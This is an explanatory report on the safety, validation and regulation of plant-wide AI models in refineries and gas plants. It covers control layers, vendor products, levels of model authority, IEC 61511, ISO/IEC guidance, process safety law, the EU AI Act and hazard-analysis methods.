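# Plant-Wide AI Models in Oil and Gas: Safety, Validation and Operator Oversight

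## How a plant is controlled and what a plant-wide model adds

A plant-wide AI model is a machine-learning model, or a tightly linked set of them, that covers several connected process units of a refinery, gas plant or petrochemical site. A process unit is a group of equipment with one job, such as a distillation column with its heaters and pumps, or a reactor and its furnace. The model uses measurements from these units to predict how they will behave together, then either advises the people who run the plant or changes control targets directly. Several companies now sell such models, and most public information about them comes from those companies.

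Any plant that buys a plant-wide AI model already has sensors, controllers, alarms and emergency equipment, which engineers have arranged in layers over decades. Whether the model is safe to use depends heavily on what those layers do and how fast they do it.

### The layers around one column

A debutaniser is a good column to follow because many refineries have one and neighbouring units constantly affect it. Its feed is a liquid mixture from the catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Butane and lighter gases leave at the top of the column and gasoline leaves at the bottom. A heat exchanger at the base, called the reboiler, boils part of the liquid. A water-cooled condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid, and a pump returns some of that liquid to the column to sharpen the separation. In some refineries, a hot oil stream from the cracker heats the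 reboiler, so the cracker supplies both the column's feed and its heat. The butane goes to an alkylation unit, which uses it to make a high-octane gasoline component.

Sensors on the column measure temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level, and most send a new value about once a second. A database called the historian stores those values with timestamps, often dropping small changes to save space. Laboratory results go into a separate system and may arrive only once or twice a day. The historian holds most of the data an AI model learns from, but it does not control anything in the plant.

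The basic process control system holds each process variable, such as a temperature, level or flow, at a target value called its setpoint. In a large plant it usually runs on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of industrial computers. When the liquid level at the base of the debutaniser rises above its setpoint, a controller opens the outlet valve a little further, and it recalculates the adjustment every second or faster. Most of these controllers use one measurement to adjust one valve. They use a formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which responds to the size of the gap between the measurement and the setpoint, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

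A column is hard to control one valve at a time, because adding reboiler heat changes the temperatures, the pressure and the condenser's load together. Advanced process control (APC) handles these interactions, most often through model predictive control. A program uses a small mathematical model of the column to forecast the next hour or so, then picks the setpoint changes that keep every variable within its limits at the lowest cost. It sends the first of those changes to the basic controllers and repeats the calculation about a minute later.

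Above that, some plants run real-time optimisation, which recalculates the most profitable operating point every few hours. Wolf and Engell (2023), in *Real‐time optimization using machine learning models*, applied it to steam allocation in an isocyanate plant and named two obstacles. Existing detailed process models may not suit real-time use, and a model's predictions never exactly match the real plant. They dealt with the first by training a neural network as a fast stand-in for the detailed model. Planning is slower still, using a linear program to work out which feeds to buy and what to make over the coming weeks.

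When the controllers fail to keep a variable within its limits, an alarm sounds and an operator has to step in. Noticing the alarm, working out the cause, choosing a response and carrying it out takes minutes, and other alarms are often sounding at the same time. Safety engineers commonly count an operator's response as a safeguard only if at least ten minutes are available for it.

The safety instrumented system acts without an operator. It is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the debutaniser, it would cut off the reboiler's heat at high pressure. The logic takes less than a second, and the valve takes a few seconds more. Relief devices are the last to act. A relief valve works without electricity, a signal or software. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the column overcomes the spring,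 and the vapour then escapes to the flare.

Suppose a cooling-water pump fails and the condenser loses most of its cooling, so vapour accumulates and the pressure climbs. Within seconds the pressure controller begins opening a vent valve at the top of the column, and it continues until the valve is fully open. A minute or two later the predictive controller may cut the reboiler's heat, if the disturbance is within the range its model covers. The high-pressure alarm gives the operator a chance to start the spare pump. If the pressure still climbs, the safety instrumented system shuts off the heat, and if that fails the relief valve opens. Engineers call such a safeguard a protection layer and credit it with reducing risk only if it is independent of the event's cause and of the other layers.

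A plant-wide model works on the same timescale as advanced control, optimisation and human decisions, which is minutes at the fastest and more often hours or days. It is too slow and too uncertain to stop that pressure rise, so the safety instrumented system and the relief valve should work the same way whether the model is right, wrong or switched off.

### What makes a model plant-wide

Vendors use "foundation model" and "platform" loosely, so this report calls a model plant-wide only if it meets three conditions. It takes in data from across the plant, including the cracker, the debutaniser, the alkylation unit and the steam system. It predicts effects across units, so an engineer who asks about running the cracker five degrees hotter gets predictions for the debutaniser's pressure and the alkylation unit's feed as well as for the cracker. And the operator on shift, the engineer who tunes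 the controllers and the planner who buys crude oil all get advice from the same model.

Older tools have some of this. A predictive controller forecasts well, but usually for only one unit. A planning program covers the whole site, but it uses a much simpler model of each unit and serves only planners. Analytics software that uses the historian's shared data may not make predictions.

One product name can also cover very different designs. At one extreme, the product is a single trained network with one set of learned parameters and one version number. Retraining it to fix a poor forecast for the debutaniser can shift its forecasts for every other unit, so engineers have to test all of it again. At the other extreme, the product combines several models, such as a forecasting model, a set of physical equations and a language model that reads documents. Engineers can test these parts separately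 and can often trace a bad recommendation to one of them. They also have to test the whole product, because a sound forecast combined with a misread operating procedure produces bad advice. The vendor may also replace one part without changing the product's name. A buyer should ask for a list of the component models, what inputs each one uses, and which of them produced the number on the operator's screen.

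### Orbital, the Foundation Process Model and Forge Plant Cognition

Orbital, from the London company Applied Computing, combines three models. A time-series model connects to the DCS, the historian and the laboratory system to forecast trends and flag anomalies. A physics-based model uses governing equations and estimates their unknown terms from live data. A language model processes piping and instrumentation diagrams, operating procedures and work orders, then produces written explanations of the reasoning and recommends actions. The outputs include early warnings of equipment trouble and setpoints that balance competing objectives. The company presents Orbital as support for human judgement, which leaves the operator or engineer to act.

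The parts depend on each other more than that description suggests. According to Applied Computing, a language model extracts the governing equations from manuals and literature. If it extracts one wrongly, the physics-based model will enforce the wrong equation, so the physics is not a fully independent check on the language model. (The section on data and documents covers what physical constraints can and cannot catch.) The company also advertises "zero hallucinations", saying that Orbital declines to answer when it lacks confidence, but offers no test result for this. The claim also depends on the model's confidence being a reliable guide to its errors, which a buyer would need to see measured.

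Applied Computing says Orbital is in use. The Next Web's *Applied Computing raises $20m to build a foundation model for the refinery* reports deployments at unnamed publicly listed upstream, refining and petrochemical companies, but says the chief executive, Callum Adamson, declined to give the number of customers. The one named user is the engineering company KBR, which has built Orbital into its INSITE 3.0 platform and uses it for ammonia production. KBR also led the $20 million funding round, and Tech.eu's *Applied Computing lands $20M to expand foundation AI for energy* reports that the two companies have a multi-year agreement to develop exclusive AI products. Because KBR is a customer, investor and business partner, its endorsement isn't independent evidence. In October 2026 the analytics company Seeq also formed a partnership with Applied Computing that Chemical Processing describes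 as combining AI anomaly detection with industrial analytics.

Applied Computing's best-known figure is that operators make decisions using less than 8% of their sensor data. The Next Web attributes the figure to the company and gives no method for it. Even if it were right, it would be hard to interpret, because basic controllers act on many readings that no operator looks at, many sensors duplicate each other, and a temperature that has stayed the same for a month needs no decision. A well-automated plant would have a low percentage. Adamson's claim that investigations which took days or weeks now take seconds also comes from the company, with no independent check.

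Imubit, which already sells AI-based process control, describes something closer to a single network. In *Introducing the Imubit Foundation Process Model*, Cohen, its chief executive, presents one deep learning model of a plant that engineers train on years of process data. They select and clean the data, add what they know of the process, and then check the trained model's error margins and how well it reproduces known physical relationships. Engineers and operators use the model to try changes before making them in the plant, practise running their own units, tune PID controllers and justify capital projects. Cohen says customers already use it, including an unnamed US refiner that trains its staff on it and an unnamed European site that uses it to track the decline of a catalyst over several years.

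Both examples fit the "several jobs" part of the definition well, but they are weaker evidence of prediction across units. The catalyst case concerns one conversion unit, and the training case could involve one unit or many. A plant that buys the product for its cross-unit forecasts should ask to see examples of them.

In the uses just listed, people act on the output. Cohen also describes a companion product on the same platform, Deep Learning Process Control, which pairs learned process models with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It runs in closed-loop mode, changing setpoints without a person approving each change, and works on top of the existing APC or directly on the DCS. The next section discusses how much of this authority to grant. One named customer is starting with advice only. In April, Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore in which the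 models estimate catalyst life and compare what-if scenarios to advise operators and engineers. The two companies call it an evaluation, plan to set performance baselines for judging the results, and will decide later whether to deploy the models.

Forge Plant Cognition is at an earlier stage. Honeywell Technologies launched it in October 2026, with the Dangote refinery at Lekki, Nigeria, as the first site. Like Orbital, it combines several tools. AI agents built on NVIDIA's open language models interpret operating data, other models check camera images for anomalies, and a digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the real plant) is used for training and planning. The refinery will supply its operating data, and Honeywell adds process knowledge and physics-based calculations. The system identifies bottlenecks and early signs of trouble and recommends corrective actions, for engineers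 and operators to act on.

The announcement describes the Dangote deployment almost entirely in the future tense, and Chemical Processing likewise reports "plans to deploy". Honeywell Technologies estimates the benefit at more than 29 cents a barrel, or over $60 million a year at full capacity. This is consistent with the refinery's capacity of 650,000 barrels a day, which at 29 cents a barrel gives about $69 million a year. But the estimate rests on preliminary data, excludes installation costs, and is described in a footnote as not guaranteed.

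Two other Honeywell projects are easy to confuse with this one. Honeywell (2026) announced in April that it was providing performance monitoring for several core units at Dangote, along with operator training simulators. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-system platform that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, after a proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais. Results from either project would be weak evidence of how Forge Plant Cognition performs.

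### Narrower models and planning tools

The most concrete operating result comes from a much narrower system. In November 2026 Evonik's C4 business, which processes hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, said it had put AI models into live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. According to Chemical Processing, engineers on the project, called COMPAS, first ran more than a million process simulations and then built models that reproduce the results within seconds. These grey-box models combine learned relationships with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. One covers the distillation that separates 1-butene from a mixed feed, and another covers a reaction that joins butenes into larger molecules. Each searches for the operating conditions that use the least energy while keeping the product within specification.

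A paper by Evonik's researchers reports that daily steam consumption in the 1-butene distillation fell by 6% on average after operators received a dashboard driven by the model in late 2024, while the product stayed within its limits. This is better evidence than anything public for the three products above, but it covers only one process, and the people who built the system measured its effect. It also compares periods before and after the change, so differences in feed, throughput or weather could account for part of the drop unless the analysis corrected for them. Chemical Processing calls the saving "associated with" the dashboard. In the published method, operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything, although Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. A model fitted to simulations also reproduces any errors in those simulations.

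Emerson (2026) announced that its Aspen Hybrid Models, which also combine physical equations with machine learning, are now part of Aramco's refinery planning system. The models predict the yield and quality of products from catalytic reformers, the units that turn naphtha into high-octane gasoline components, and are being extended to hydrocrackers. Their output improves feedstock blending and margin forecasts across many sites, but operators can't use it to decide what to do in the next ten minutes.

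The release gives an accuracy of "up to 98.5%" in key refinery units. This is the best case for selected units, and the same release also lists 98.5% among the benefits that Aramco "aims to achieve". Emerson doesn't define the accuracy measure, which matters because some measures give high scores without any modelling. For example, if a reformer's yield always falls between 80% and 84%, a fixed guess of 82% would be off by at most 2.5% of the true value, so it would score at least 97.5% on a simple percentage-error measure. An accuracy figure is therefore informative only when compared with the score of the method the model replaced.

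ADNOC's planning agents are even further from the control room. On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi oil company signed an agreement with OpenAI and the technology group G42. According to ADNOC's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, the platform will help its teams with "field master planning" and will support experts "who will retain oversight of consequential decisions". ADNOC does not specify there which decisions are consequential. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes the first two uses: a joint plan for a whole oil field, drawing on data from thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities, and a running estimate of what each barrel is worth while still underground. ADNOC expects to prepare development plans in hours instead of months, but it has only just contracted for the system. It does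 have some experience to build on, as it already describes AI tools that compare drilling new wells with improving existing ones. A bad field plan can waste a great deal of money, but engineers have months or years to find the mistake, far longer than they would have with a bad setpoint on a debutaniser.

### One model or several

The argument for a single model is that faults and remedies cross unit boundaries. Suppose the cracker's operators raise its reactor temperature. The cracker makes more light gas, the debutaniser's condenser can't keep up, and the column's pressure rises. The column's operator cuts the reboiler heat, which lowers the pressure but leaves butane in the gasoline, so the gasoline goes off specification and the alkylation unit runs short of feed. The better remedy was probably at the cracker, but a model of the debutaniser alone can't find it because it doesn't include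 the cracker. The Next Web reports that Orbital can flag an anomaly, trace its cause and check whether a proposed fix creates a problem elsewhere, within minutes. This capability would be useful, but it is the company's own claim, and none of the three vendors' descriptions gives an error figure for predictions that cross from one unit to another. Cohen's more practical argument for a single model is that every separate model needs its own inputs, tuning and upkeep.

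The argument for separate models is that their errors are easier to contain. If a model of the debutaniser is wrong, the bad advice is confined to the debutaniser. The cracker's model uses its own data and assumptions, so if the two models give different figures for the flow between the units, an engineer has a reason to investigate. In a single model, one faulty flow meter can skew the operator's advice, the optimiser's targets and the planner's forecast in the same direction, leaving no discrepancy between them to reveal the fault. Separate models are also easier to test. A plant-wide model has to handle combinations of operating regimes, which are distinct ways of running equipment, such as start-up or reduced load. Ten units with three regimes each allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Most of them will never occur, but someone has to establish which ones do and whether the model's data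 covers them.

The value of a plant-wide model should depend largely on how tightly the units are linked. Where units share heat and feed as closely as a cracker and its debutaniser, separate models will keep missing causes, so the case for a plant-wide model is strong. There is less to gain where storage tanks sit between the units, because a disturbance takes hours or days to pass and people have time to coordinate. For most sites, it seems sensible to use a plant-wide model to look for causes and propose remedies, while separate unit models and the existing controllers keep their own limits. Cohen's proposal looks compatible with this, since it leaves the planning program, the APC and the training systems in place. But he also proposes tuning controllers and training operators on the one shared model, and a site that does both will pass the model's mistakes to the controllers and operators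 it relies on to catch them.

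## Deciding what the model may do and which rules apply

How far a plant-wide model's mistakes can spread depends on what the site lets the model do. Before connecting the model to anything, the site should decide this in a written statement of intended use. The statement lists the units the model covers, the operating regimes in which people may rely on it, the data it reads, its outputs, who uses each output, and what it may not do.

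A written scope for the model might limit it to the cracker, the debutaniser and the alkylation unit in steady production at 70% to 100% of design feed. Under this scope, nobody relies on the model during start-up or shutdown, or while a cooling-water pump is out of service. It reads a named list of historian tags and the daily laboratory results, but no maintenance records. It forecasts the debutaniser's pressure and the butane left in the gasoline for the next four hours, and recommends setpoints to the shift operator and the process engineer. It may not write to a controller, silence or re-rank an alarm, propose a new shutdown limit, or advise on bypassing a safety function or restarting after a trip (an automatic shutdown).

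The list of forbidden actions deserves the most care. A product that includes a language model will answer almost any question, so an operator can ask it how to bypass a trip even if the site bought it for another purpose. A statement such as "optimises site performance with a human in the loop" does not forbid any action or give testers anything to check.

### Five levels of authority

One model can report on a compressor, recommend setpoints for a column and adjust a third unit by itself, so the site has to set the authority of each output separately. The five levels below are a working scale that no standard prescribes. Each level also needs the evidence listed for the levels before it. Shadow operation, at level 3, means running the model on live data while nobody uses its recommendations.

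| Level | What the model does | What a wrong output can do | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Shows calculated or forecast values | Gives people a false picture of the plant | Forecast errors on the site's own data, for each operating regime |
| 2. Diagnosis | Names a likely cause, or indicates that equipment is healthy | Sends people to the wrong equipment while the real fault grows | Results on known past faults, including the number missed |
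| 3. Recommending an action | Proposes a specific change, which a person makes | Leads a person to make a hazardous change | Shadow operation, and trials of whether operators refuse bad advice |
| 4. Changing setpoints within limits | Makes the change itself, inside a fixed range | Moves several units towards their limits before anyone reviews it | Tests of the limits, of lost or frozen data, and of the return to ordinary control |
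| 5. Acting in a safety function | Decides whether to bring the plant to a safe state | Leaves the plant unprotected in an emergency, or shuts it down needlessly | Full compliance with the standard for safety instrumented systems |

Suppose a furnace heats crude oil to 360 °C before distillation, and the model calculates that an outlet temperature of 366 °C would recover more diesel. The furnace has to fire harder to reach that temperature, which makes the tube walls hotter. Some of the oil touching them turns to coke, a solid that sticks to the inside of the tube. The coke insulates the metal from the oil that cools it, so the wall gets hotter still even if the outlet temperature stays the same. A tube that runs too hot for long enough stretches, thins and can burst, feeding hot oil into the fire.

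The levels measure the model's authority, and a low level does not guarantee low risk. At level 1 the model only forecasts the diesel yield at 366 °C, and a bad forecast mostly costs money. At level 2 it might attribute a high tube-wall temperature reading to a faulty sensor. If that diagnosis is wrong, the operators will ignore a real hot spot, which could be worse than following a bad recommendation about yield.

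At level 3 the operator receives the advice to go to 366 °C. The operator can see the outlet temperature on the screen but not the coke in the tubes. The useful evidence is therefore the model's performance late in a furnace's run, when the tubes are fouled. An average error over the whole year could hide poor performance in that period. At level 4 the model raises the setpoint itself, so the site has to define "within limits" carefully. A limit of 2 °C an hour with no ceiling still allows a rise of 20 °C in ten hours. The ceiling should be set in the control system, where retraining the model can't change it, and a high tube-wall temperature should block any further increase.

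At level 5, the model would decide whether to cut off the furnace's fuel. Its results on diesel yield are irrelevant to that decision, and an ordinary trip already cuts off the fuel at a fixed limit. There seems to be little reason for a site to give a plant-wide model this authority. Imubit's closed-loop product would work at level 4, while its pilot with Evonik in Singapore goes no higher than level 3.

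### Why approved advice can still be safety-related

A person's approval removes less risk than it seems to. The operator who approves the furnace change relies partly on information that the model selected, and nobody can check a forecast across three units in their head. *AI on the fast track*, an article from Havtil, Norway's regulator for petroleum safety, cites research that found users understand a system less, and monitor it less reliably, as it becomes more capable and complex. Havtil proposes detecting unsafe conditions independently of the system that contains AI. Approval also doesn't help when the model misses a fault and gives no warning, because the operator has nothing to approve.

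For each output, a site can ask what would happen if operators followed the advice every time, including when it is wrong, and what would happen if they took the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. If either habit could bring the plant to the point where a trip or a relief valve has to act, the output is safety-related and belongs in the hazard review.

A model can be safety-related without being a safeguard. To claim risk reduction from a protection layer, a site must show that the layer is independent, can stop the particular event in the time available, and can be tested and audited. A plant-wide model will normally fail on independence because it reads the same instruments as the basic controllers. At levels 3 and 4, its own output may also have started the event, in which case the hazard review should list it as a cause. Retraining is also a problem, because the last test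 was done on the model as it was before retraining.

Taking risk-reduction credit for early warnings lets a site do without another safeguard, such as a second shutdown valve. If the warnings turn out to be bad, the site has neither the valve nor the protection that was meant to replace it. A vendor could fairly object that early warnings do prevent accidents, and that giving them no credit understates the benefit. They may well prevent some, in which case a site that takes no credit has a safer plant than its calculations show.

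An operator's response to a model's warning might earn credit, but only if the warning uses instruments that the initiating fault can't affect, leaves enough time to respond, has a written response, and comes from a frozen and tested version of the model. The credit also must not duplicate any already taken for the same operator answering another alarm. A plain high-temperature alarm meets these conditions far more easily. The fixed ceiling on the furnace setpoint might also earn credit in its own right, but only if it is independent of the model.

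### IEC 61511 and the standards for AI in safety functions

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Under it, a company first assesses hazards and risks to decide what each safety function must do and how reliable it must be. The reliability target is a safety integrity level, or SIL. On average, a SIL 1 function may fail fewer than one in ten times it is needed, a SIL 2 function fewer than one in 100 and a SIL 3 function fewer than one in 1,000. The company then writes a safety requirements specification, designs the system to it and validates the installed system against it. People independent of the project team assess the result before the hazard is present. In operation, the site tests the functions periodically and analyses the effect of any modification before making it.

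Two of the standard's rules matter most for a plant-wide model. The safety instrumented system must be separate enough from the basic process control system that a fault in one does not compromise the other. A protection layer in the basic control system that does not itself meet IEC 61511 can be credited with a risk-reduction factor of at most ten. There is no basis for giving more credit than that to a model that runs on an ordinary server and takes its data from the historian, and usually no basis for crediting it with any risk reduction.

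Level 5 would also be hard to validate by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails in fewer than one in 100 demands, engineers need 299 realistic demands in a row without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just below 0.05. For one in 1,000, they need almost 3,000. Real emergencies are too rare to supply that many, simulated ones have to resemble real ones, and the count restarts whenever the model is retrained. Engineers can avoid much of this testing with conventional safety logic because they can read it and test each path through it.

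IEC 61511 has no requirements written for machine learning. The nearest published guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements, and it separates three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, as in level 5.
- Safety functions without AI that protect equipment under AI control. A plant-wide model at level 4 belongs here, with its trips and relief valves left as they were.
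- AI that helps people design and develop safety functions.

A site can start using the model in the third way without noticing. If an engineer asks the plant-wide model how fast the debutaniser's pressure rises after a pump failure and sets the shutdown limit from the answer, the model has influenced a safety function, even though that function contains no AI. The statement of intended use should either forbid this or require an independent calculation.

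For the first use, ISO/IEC consider compatibility with functional safety requirements demonstrable where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output, but hard to show where no such model exists. They also warn that learning from common cases can steer a function away from rare but critical ones. A model trained on thousands of ordinary days and two pump failures has this problem. They add that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification as the function's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The report's classes and usage levels for AI differ from the five above, so a contract should specify which scale it uses.

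A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements, but it is still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, lists the requirements as a project and describes them as for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposal for that part, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3, which will give examples, has reached the furthest stage on public record. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If a vendor advertises compliance with TS 22440, a buyer should ask which draft the vendor used.

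### Duties that already bind the site

Process safety law applies to AI even though it does not mention it. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces the process safety management standard at sites that hold more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals. The employer must document the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures and flows, and keep written operating procedures. It must also analyse the hazards of each process and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. Before anyone alters the process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must carry out a formal review called management of change. The review covers the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and the employer must train affected workers before the change takes effect.

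A model that writes setpoints changes at least one of these things. An employer could argue that an advisory screen changes none of them, but that argument is weaker once a written procedure requires operators to consult the screen. Individual recommendations can also need a review. If the documented upper limit for the furnace outlet is 365 °C, going to 366 °C is a change that needs approval beforehand, whether the proposal comes from a person or the model.

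The EU's Seveso III Directive more broadly requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they have done so. Every operator must have a major-accident prevention policy and carry it out through a safety management system. Operators of sites with the largest quantities must also write a safety report and review it at least every five years and before any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. Each member state puts the directive into its own law.

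Great Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015 implemented Seveso III and remained in force after Brexit, so the duties are much the same as in the EU. In England, the Environment Agency enforces the regulations jointly with the Health and Safety Executive or, at nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, according to the government's policy paper *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*.

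In practice, an American site can check a proposed model against a list, while a European or British site must show that its measures are sufficient, which leaves more room for judgement and more to explain after an accident. In both systems the site's operator holds the duty, even when it buys the model from a vendor. IEC 61511 is not law in any of these places, but regulators use it as a benchmark of good practice, and American inspectors have long used the US version that way.

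Both regulators with public positions on AI in this industry consider existing law enough to act on. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that British safety law applies whatever the technology, because it sets goals without prescribing how to meet them. A company must assess the risk of any AI use that affects health and safety at work, including the cyber risk, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE has also examined AI in process safety at major-hazard sites, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. It will study how cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving one's thinking to a tool, affects people in major-hazard industries. For 2026/27, it plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI. HSE's online position did not promise this guidance at the end of December 2025, so British sites can expect more detail soon.

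Havtil took the same legal position in its 2025 letter to companies, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence and safety*, which describes the petroleum rules as technology-neutral and equally applicable to AI. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz argues that greater uncertainty calls for caution and reports finding examples of the opposite. An earlier article, Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry*, insists that companies must own and control the risk when they buy finished products to save money, often ones made for other industries. This fits a plant-wide model well, since the vendor knows the software but only the site's staff know the furnace. The oil and gas producers' association IOGP (2026) published principles for responsible AI in April, covering operational safety and governance among other things, but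 they are an industry commitment and don't replace any of these duties.

### Whether the EU AI Act treats the model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and tests of accuracy and robustness. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I).

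Annex III covers critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm summary, lists three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines that must all hold. The provider must intend the AI to be a safety component. The AI must be used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heat or water. The company using it must be a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

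A refinery's ordinary operations fall outside the second condition, because the list does not include oil. The Resilience Directive does include oil refining, so a government can designate a refinery as critical while its AI stays outside Annex III. The case is less certain for a refinery that sells heat to a district network or electricity to the grid, at least for the part of the model that manages those exports. It is also less certain for a plant that processes natural gas for the network.

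A gas supply network clearly meets the second condition, so the outcome depends on its designation and on the meaning of "safety component". In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended that definition. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or user assistance do not qualify, but a further paragraph includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so calling a product an optimiser does not settle whether it qualifies.

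The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the draft example of a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline. The tool is not high-risk, because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. By the same reasoning, the case for treating a model that adjusts pressures across a gas network as not high-risk is stronger if separate overpressure protection would contain its errors. If the model's failure could defeat that protection, the model looks like a safety component, even if its vendor describes it differently.

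The European Commission's examples of advisory tools are hard to reconcile. One high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. The Commission excludes a system that warns the grid control centre of coming outages, because the warning is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. It also excludes anomaly detection that a human operator checks. The distinction seems to depend on how closely the advice bears on a critical decision, and human approval alone doesn't exempt a tool. A tool that advises a gas network's controllers when to isolate a section of main would be close to the high-risk example. An advisory tool in a refinery falls outside Annex III because oil isn't listed there.

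The refinery still has to check whether EU product laws make its AI system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. They include the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown is one example of a safety component. An example closer to the refinery's furnace is a system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.

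A manufacturer selling a new furnace with such an optimiser built in would need to consider that example. A plant-wide model that the site adds years later is harder to classify. The draft allows for add-ons and remote services, but the AI must be, or be intended to be, part of the regulated product, and a model covering ten units is hard to describe as part of any one vessel. The Pressure Equipment Directive also excludes equipment that a user assembles on site under its own responsibility, as in industrial installations. An advisory plant-wide model in a refinery is therefore probably not high-risk by this route, but one that controls firing or pressure needs legal advice for each piece of equipment. For machinery such as compressors, the July amendment moves the detailed AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

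Which rules apply will depend partly on how the vendor describes the model. The European Commission looks for the intended purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, and its draft list of safety functions includes detecting situations that may lead to physical harm. Applied Computing and Honeywell both advertise early warning of equipment trouble. A buyer should ask the vendor whether the warnings are about lost production or danger to people, and should make sure that the contract, the brochure and the site's statement of intended use agree.

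These readings could change. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May, before the July amendment. According to the introductory chapter, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms from the amended text that the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A provider that has lawfully placed a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The amending law does not specify whether retraining counts as such a change, so a plant-wide model that its vendor retrains every few months may not keep that exemption for long. Under the amended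 Act, a refinery in the EU that uses AI must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, whatever class the model falls into.

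## Finding the hazards that a shared model creates

A refinery already has a hazard review for its debutaniser, usually a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of operators and engineers divides the plant into sections called nodes, then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" with process parameters. For example, "more" and "pressure" give the deviation "more pressure in the column". For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards.

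The team can examine a recommendation in the same way, because it can also be missing, too large or late. *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, a chapter of a best-practice guide, covers CHAZOP, which extends the method to a full examination of a computer control system. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) proposes a version for systems that learn from data. Each node is a function, and the team also examines the data and commands that pass between nodes. Under this approach, the link from the plant-wide model to the operator's screen becomes a node, with parameters that include the recommended value, its arrival time and the confidence displayed with it.

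Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works in HSE's science division, but his proposals are not HSE policy. Although his example is a self-driving vehicle in a factory, the words are easy to apply to the debutaniser. "Overconfidence" might lead a team to consider a narrow forecast range on an afternoon hotter than any in the training data, and "drift" a condenser that has fouled since the last retraining.

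HAZOP teams examine one node at a time, so they can miss a hazard that arises between two units unless someone on the team knows the units are connected. A plant-wide model acts on many nodes at once, which makes this weakness more serious.

### Working through one recommendation

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the connections between the parts of a system. Analysts who use it treat an accident as a failure of control, not only as a chain of component failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, then draw the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. They list the commands that would be unsafe in some situation, write a constraint to prevent each one, and look for what could cause it.

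Whether advice counts as a command is debatable, since the operator may refuse it. The handbook distinguishes control from obedience, because pilots may disobey air traffic control when safety requires it. But unlike air traffic control, an advisory model has no authority over the people it advises. Analysing advice as a command still seems wise, because the analyst then has to consider what happens if the advice is absent or late.

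Take the recommendation "cut the debutaniser's reboiler heat by 10%", which is a sensible response when the condenser loses part of its cooling.

The model might not give a recommendation when one is needed. Suppose the condenser has fouled, but the model still bases its forecasts on last spring's capacity. The pressure rises and no recommendation appears. An operator who usually gets advice within a minute may assume nothing is wrong. The high-pressure alarm and the written response to it must therefore work without the model.

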